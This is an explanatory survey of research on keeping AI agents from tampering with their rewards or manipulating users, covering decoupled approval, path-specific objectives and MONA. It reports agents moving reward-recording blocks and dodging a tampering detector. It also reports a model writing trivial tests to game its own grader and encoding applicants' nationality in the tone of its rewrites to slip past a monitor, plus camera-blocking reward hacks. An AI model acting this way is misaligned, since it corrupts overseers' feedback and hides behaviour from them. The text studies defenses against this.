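When an agent is learning a person's preferences, it may be unclear what fact it is supposed to discover. An uninfluenceable process requires an answer that exists independently of the agent's behaviour, but people often form a preference while someone is asking them about it. The counterfactual version supplies an answer, but it excludes anything the person learned from the agent. Suppose an assistant tells a patient about a serious side effect, and she decides against a drug she had wanted. Without the assistant, she would never have heard of the side effect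 and would still want the drug, so an agent that maximises her counterfactual preferences would keep helping her get it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will replace the learning process itself, so it has no reason to stop them. A designer can then repair a bad method of learning preferences, but she still has to notice that it is bad.

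### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, begin with an assistant that might teach its user to give high ratings. In their design, the agent picks two actions independently at each step, using the same policy. It performs one and asks a supervisor about the other. Training uses only the answer to the question:

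$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, d\; \frac{\partial \log \pi(k \mid s)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters of the policy $\pi$, $k$ is the action the agent asked about in state $s$, $d$ is the possibly corrupted feedback it received, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The supervisor's approval is meant to account for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent maximises only the immediate approval.

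To see why this works, suppose the supervisor gives honest work 1 point and tampering 0, but tampering raises any feedback that arrives at that step by 10 points. Suppose also that the agent tampers a tenth of the time.

| Method | Average feedback credited to honest work | Average feedback credited to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the action taken | 1 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Feedback on a separately chosen action | 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

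In the first row, training strengthens tampering. In the second, the agent gets the extra points equally often whichever action the question was about, so honest work keeps its 1-point lead. The agent can still corrupt the feedback, but the action that corrupts it no longer gets the credit.

Uesato and colleagues tested the design in REALab, the simulated world in which an agent can move the blocks that record its reward. The agent could collect small apples and then unlock a door to reach a large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points. This includes accidents, so even an agent trained on the true reward was counted as tampering in 6% of episodes.

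| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
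| Ordinary learning on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from using approval and a one-step horizon, and the rest comes from decoupling. An agent trained on approval of its own actions didn't seek out the blocks, but picked them up if it passed them while gathering apples. The agent learned to evade the detector by spinning between two blocks and moving each a little at a time.

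The approval in this experiment came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards. A human supervisor would find the job harder, because she would have to judge actions without seeing their results. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the feedback equally for every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise the feedback specifically when the agent asks about those same actions.

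Only some persuasion satisfies the assumption. A joke that puts a rater in a good mood may raise every score by about the same amount, in which case decoupling removes the incentive to tell it. But an argument usually favours one kind of answer. Suppose a rater gives complete summaries 7 points and summaries with missing findings 5, but gives the latter 9 after reading a note that says the missing findings are unimportant. If the assistant leaves out findings and attaches the note in a fraction $p$ of its summaries, the rater gives an average of $5 + 4p$ points when asked about such a summary. Complete summaries still score higher if $p$ is less than one half, so decoupling protects the rater while the argument is rare.

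That calculation assumes she forgets the note before the next question. If the note changes her mind for good, a single one could be enough, because she will give 9 points to every later summary with missing findings that the assistant asks about. Separating the question from the action protects her much better from temporary influence than from a lasting change in her standard.

### Ignoring one route to the reward

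Each of these designs protects a particular part of the reward process. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise them with *path-specific objectives*, which reward an agent for the effects of its action along some causal paths but not others. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, and a *delicate* part, $Z$. A part of the state is delicate if it has two properties:

- It is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no acceptable ranking of users' political beliefs, for example.
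- It is *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily change it for the worse.

The method also requires the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

To evaluate an action $a$, the designer chooses a default action $\bar a$. The agent then maximises the expected value of

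$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\; \mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\; a}$$

This is the total reward the agent would receive if it took action $a$ and then followed the policy $\pi$, while the delicate state $Z$ developed as it would have after the default action. No path leads from the agent's choice through $Z$ to this quantity, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over $Z$.

In one example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gets the agent there late. On the short path, a person is standing in the way beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

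| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. A designer who foresaw this could add a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the total to −1 and make the long path the better choice. But penalties work only if the designer can list the bad outcomes and say how bad each one is, which is difficult for subtle states.

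With a path-specific objective, the agent evaluates its options as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did. Barging gains it nothing in this evaluation, because the short path would still be blocked, so it takes the long path for a reward of 1. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and may knock the person into the river by accident. If it does, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to the actual state of the path. Its average reward is 1.43, or 0.9 if the designer subtracts the penalty for barging.

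The designer has to estimate how the delicate state would have developed by default. She can simulate a policy she trusts, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or assume that the state stays the same. Several of the earlier designs correspond to one of these choices. Current-RF optimisation holds the reward function fixed, and counterfactual reward functions rely on a trusted policy. Decoupled approval uses the agent's own policy but draws a second action from it.

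For effects that last more than one step, designers generally can't use experiments to find the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. They have to compute it in a simulation or make further assumptions, and a simulation of a person's mind is much harder to check than one of a program. Someone also has to decide which parts of the mind are delicate. If a designer marked a pupil's beliefs as delicate, an AI maths tutor would lose its incentive to teach her as well as its incentive to mislead her. A path-specific objective had the same effect in the signalling game that Sahbane and colleagues studied.

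#### A recommender with no incentive to change its users

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty to the site, since a recommender may legitimately earn loyalty through good service. Population-based training uses a score to decide which recommenders to copy. The researchers calculated this score as if users' interests had stayed the same or had developed by default, so a recommender gained nothing in this selection by making its users more predictable.

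In 100 runs, interests drifted more slowly with the change than without it, and the recommenders were about as accurate as before. All three ways of estimating the default worked about equally well. Krueger and colleagues had tried a different remedy, moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. It looked effective at first but eventually led to more drift.

None of the methods stopped the drift. The simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes their interests faster because it keeps showing the same topics. The path-specific objective removed the reward for changing users, but any articles the recommender showed them still changed their interests.

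### One step at a time, with someone else's foresight

Another way to keep an agent from setting up rewards for itself is to give it a horizon of one step. On its own, this makes the agent short-sighted about its work as well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine a one-step horizon with approval from an overseer who looks further ahead. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) In state $s$, the agent picks the action

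$$\arg\max_{a}\ \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. All the paths from the action through later states to later rewards are then missing from the diagram, so the agent has no incentive to influence anything after the current step.

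This improves on a plain one-step horizon. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting user gave 3 points to clickbait and 2 to news, so a short-sighted system showed clickbait. An overseer who expects clickbait to reduce her trust in the site can subtract 2 points from clickbait's approval score, leaving it with 1 point to news's 2.

#### Tests on language models

The researchers tested MONA on versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which its own tests graded. It was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not thorough ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that an inadequate program could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward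 but wrote better programs. Both models were rewarded in the same way at each step and differed only in whether rewards from the second step influenced the first.

In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan, seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, and doubtfully for an English one, whom it was supposed to reject. The monitor almost never detected this. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

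The first task is a good analogy for an agent that influences how someone will judge its later work, such as an assistant that spends weeks teaching a rater to value brevity. But in both tasks, the model learned to exploit a test suite or its own later decision, not a person's opinion.

Hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and approval for the rewritten application depended on how that decision turned out. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what it achieves.

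#### What MONA costs and what it leaves

An overseer can't approve of a strategy whose value she doesn't see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite move 37 in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could still usually detect and correct.

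The overseer also has to judge actions well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies a gridworld in which an agent can block a camera and then score twice for a task it should do once. In the original researchers' data, agents used this trick 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA training with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a program that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to good behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. It had very little training, and an agent that can do very little has few chances to cheat, so the result is little evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

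MONA doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded within the same step, so it protects an overseer much less from the answer she is judging than from influence built up over earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say it can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer is approved immediately. The agent also still has an incentive to convince the overseer that its action will turn out well. Asking the agent to explain its plan first may help her judge it, but it also gives the agent another chance to persuade her.

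### Not trying to influence, and trying not to

All these designs are meant to produce an agent that isn't trying to influence the protected variable. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt distinguish this from an agent that tries not to influence the variable or tries to keep it constant. Carroll and colleagues' penalty on preference shifts is of the second type, because it gives a recommender a reason to avoid certain changes.

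Suppose a friend takes a user birdwatching and she loves it. A feed designed to keep her interests constant has a reason to show her fewer articles about birds, so that the new interest fades. A feed with no incentive over her interests simply shows her more articles about birds, which is better in this case. But suppose the articles she enjoys most are gradually making her hate her neighbours. The first feed would hold some of them back, while a feed with no incentive over her views would keep showing them because she enjoys them. Similarly, the agent in the ice cream example won't push anyone into the river to clear the path, but it has no incentive to rescue someone who falls in.

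An agent that isn't trying to influence a person is therefore safe for her only if she is stable in the sense that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt define. They suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for a reward function that designers can isolate. An agent with no incentive to change a scoring program on another computer is unlikely to rewrite it by accident. They think the assumption might also hold for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. They also describe how it could fail, since the content that most interests a user, given her present views, may also radicalise her. No experiment can show that every ordinary use of a system is harmless, though one such case is enough to show that a person is unstable.

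Political opinions shifted slightly after users of X switched on its algorithmic feed, which gives some idea of how stable such opinions are. If the algorithm gained nothing from that shift, there was no incentive for these designs to remove, and the same posts would have shifted the same users' opinions even with one of the designs in place.
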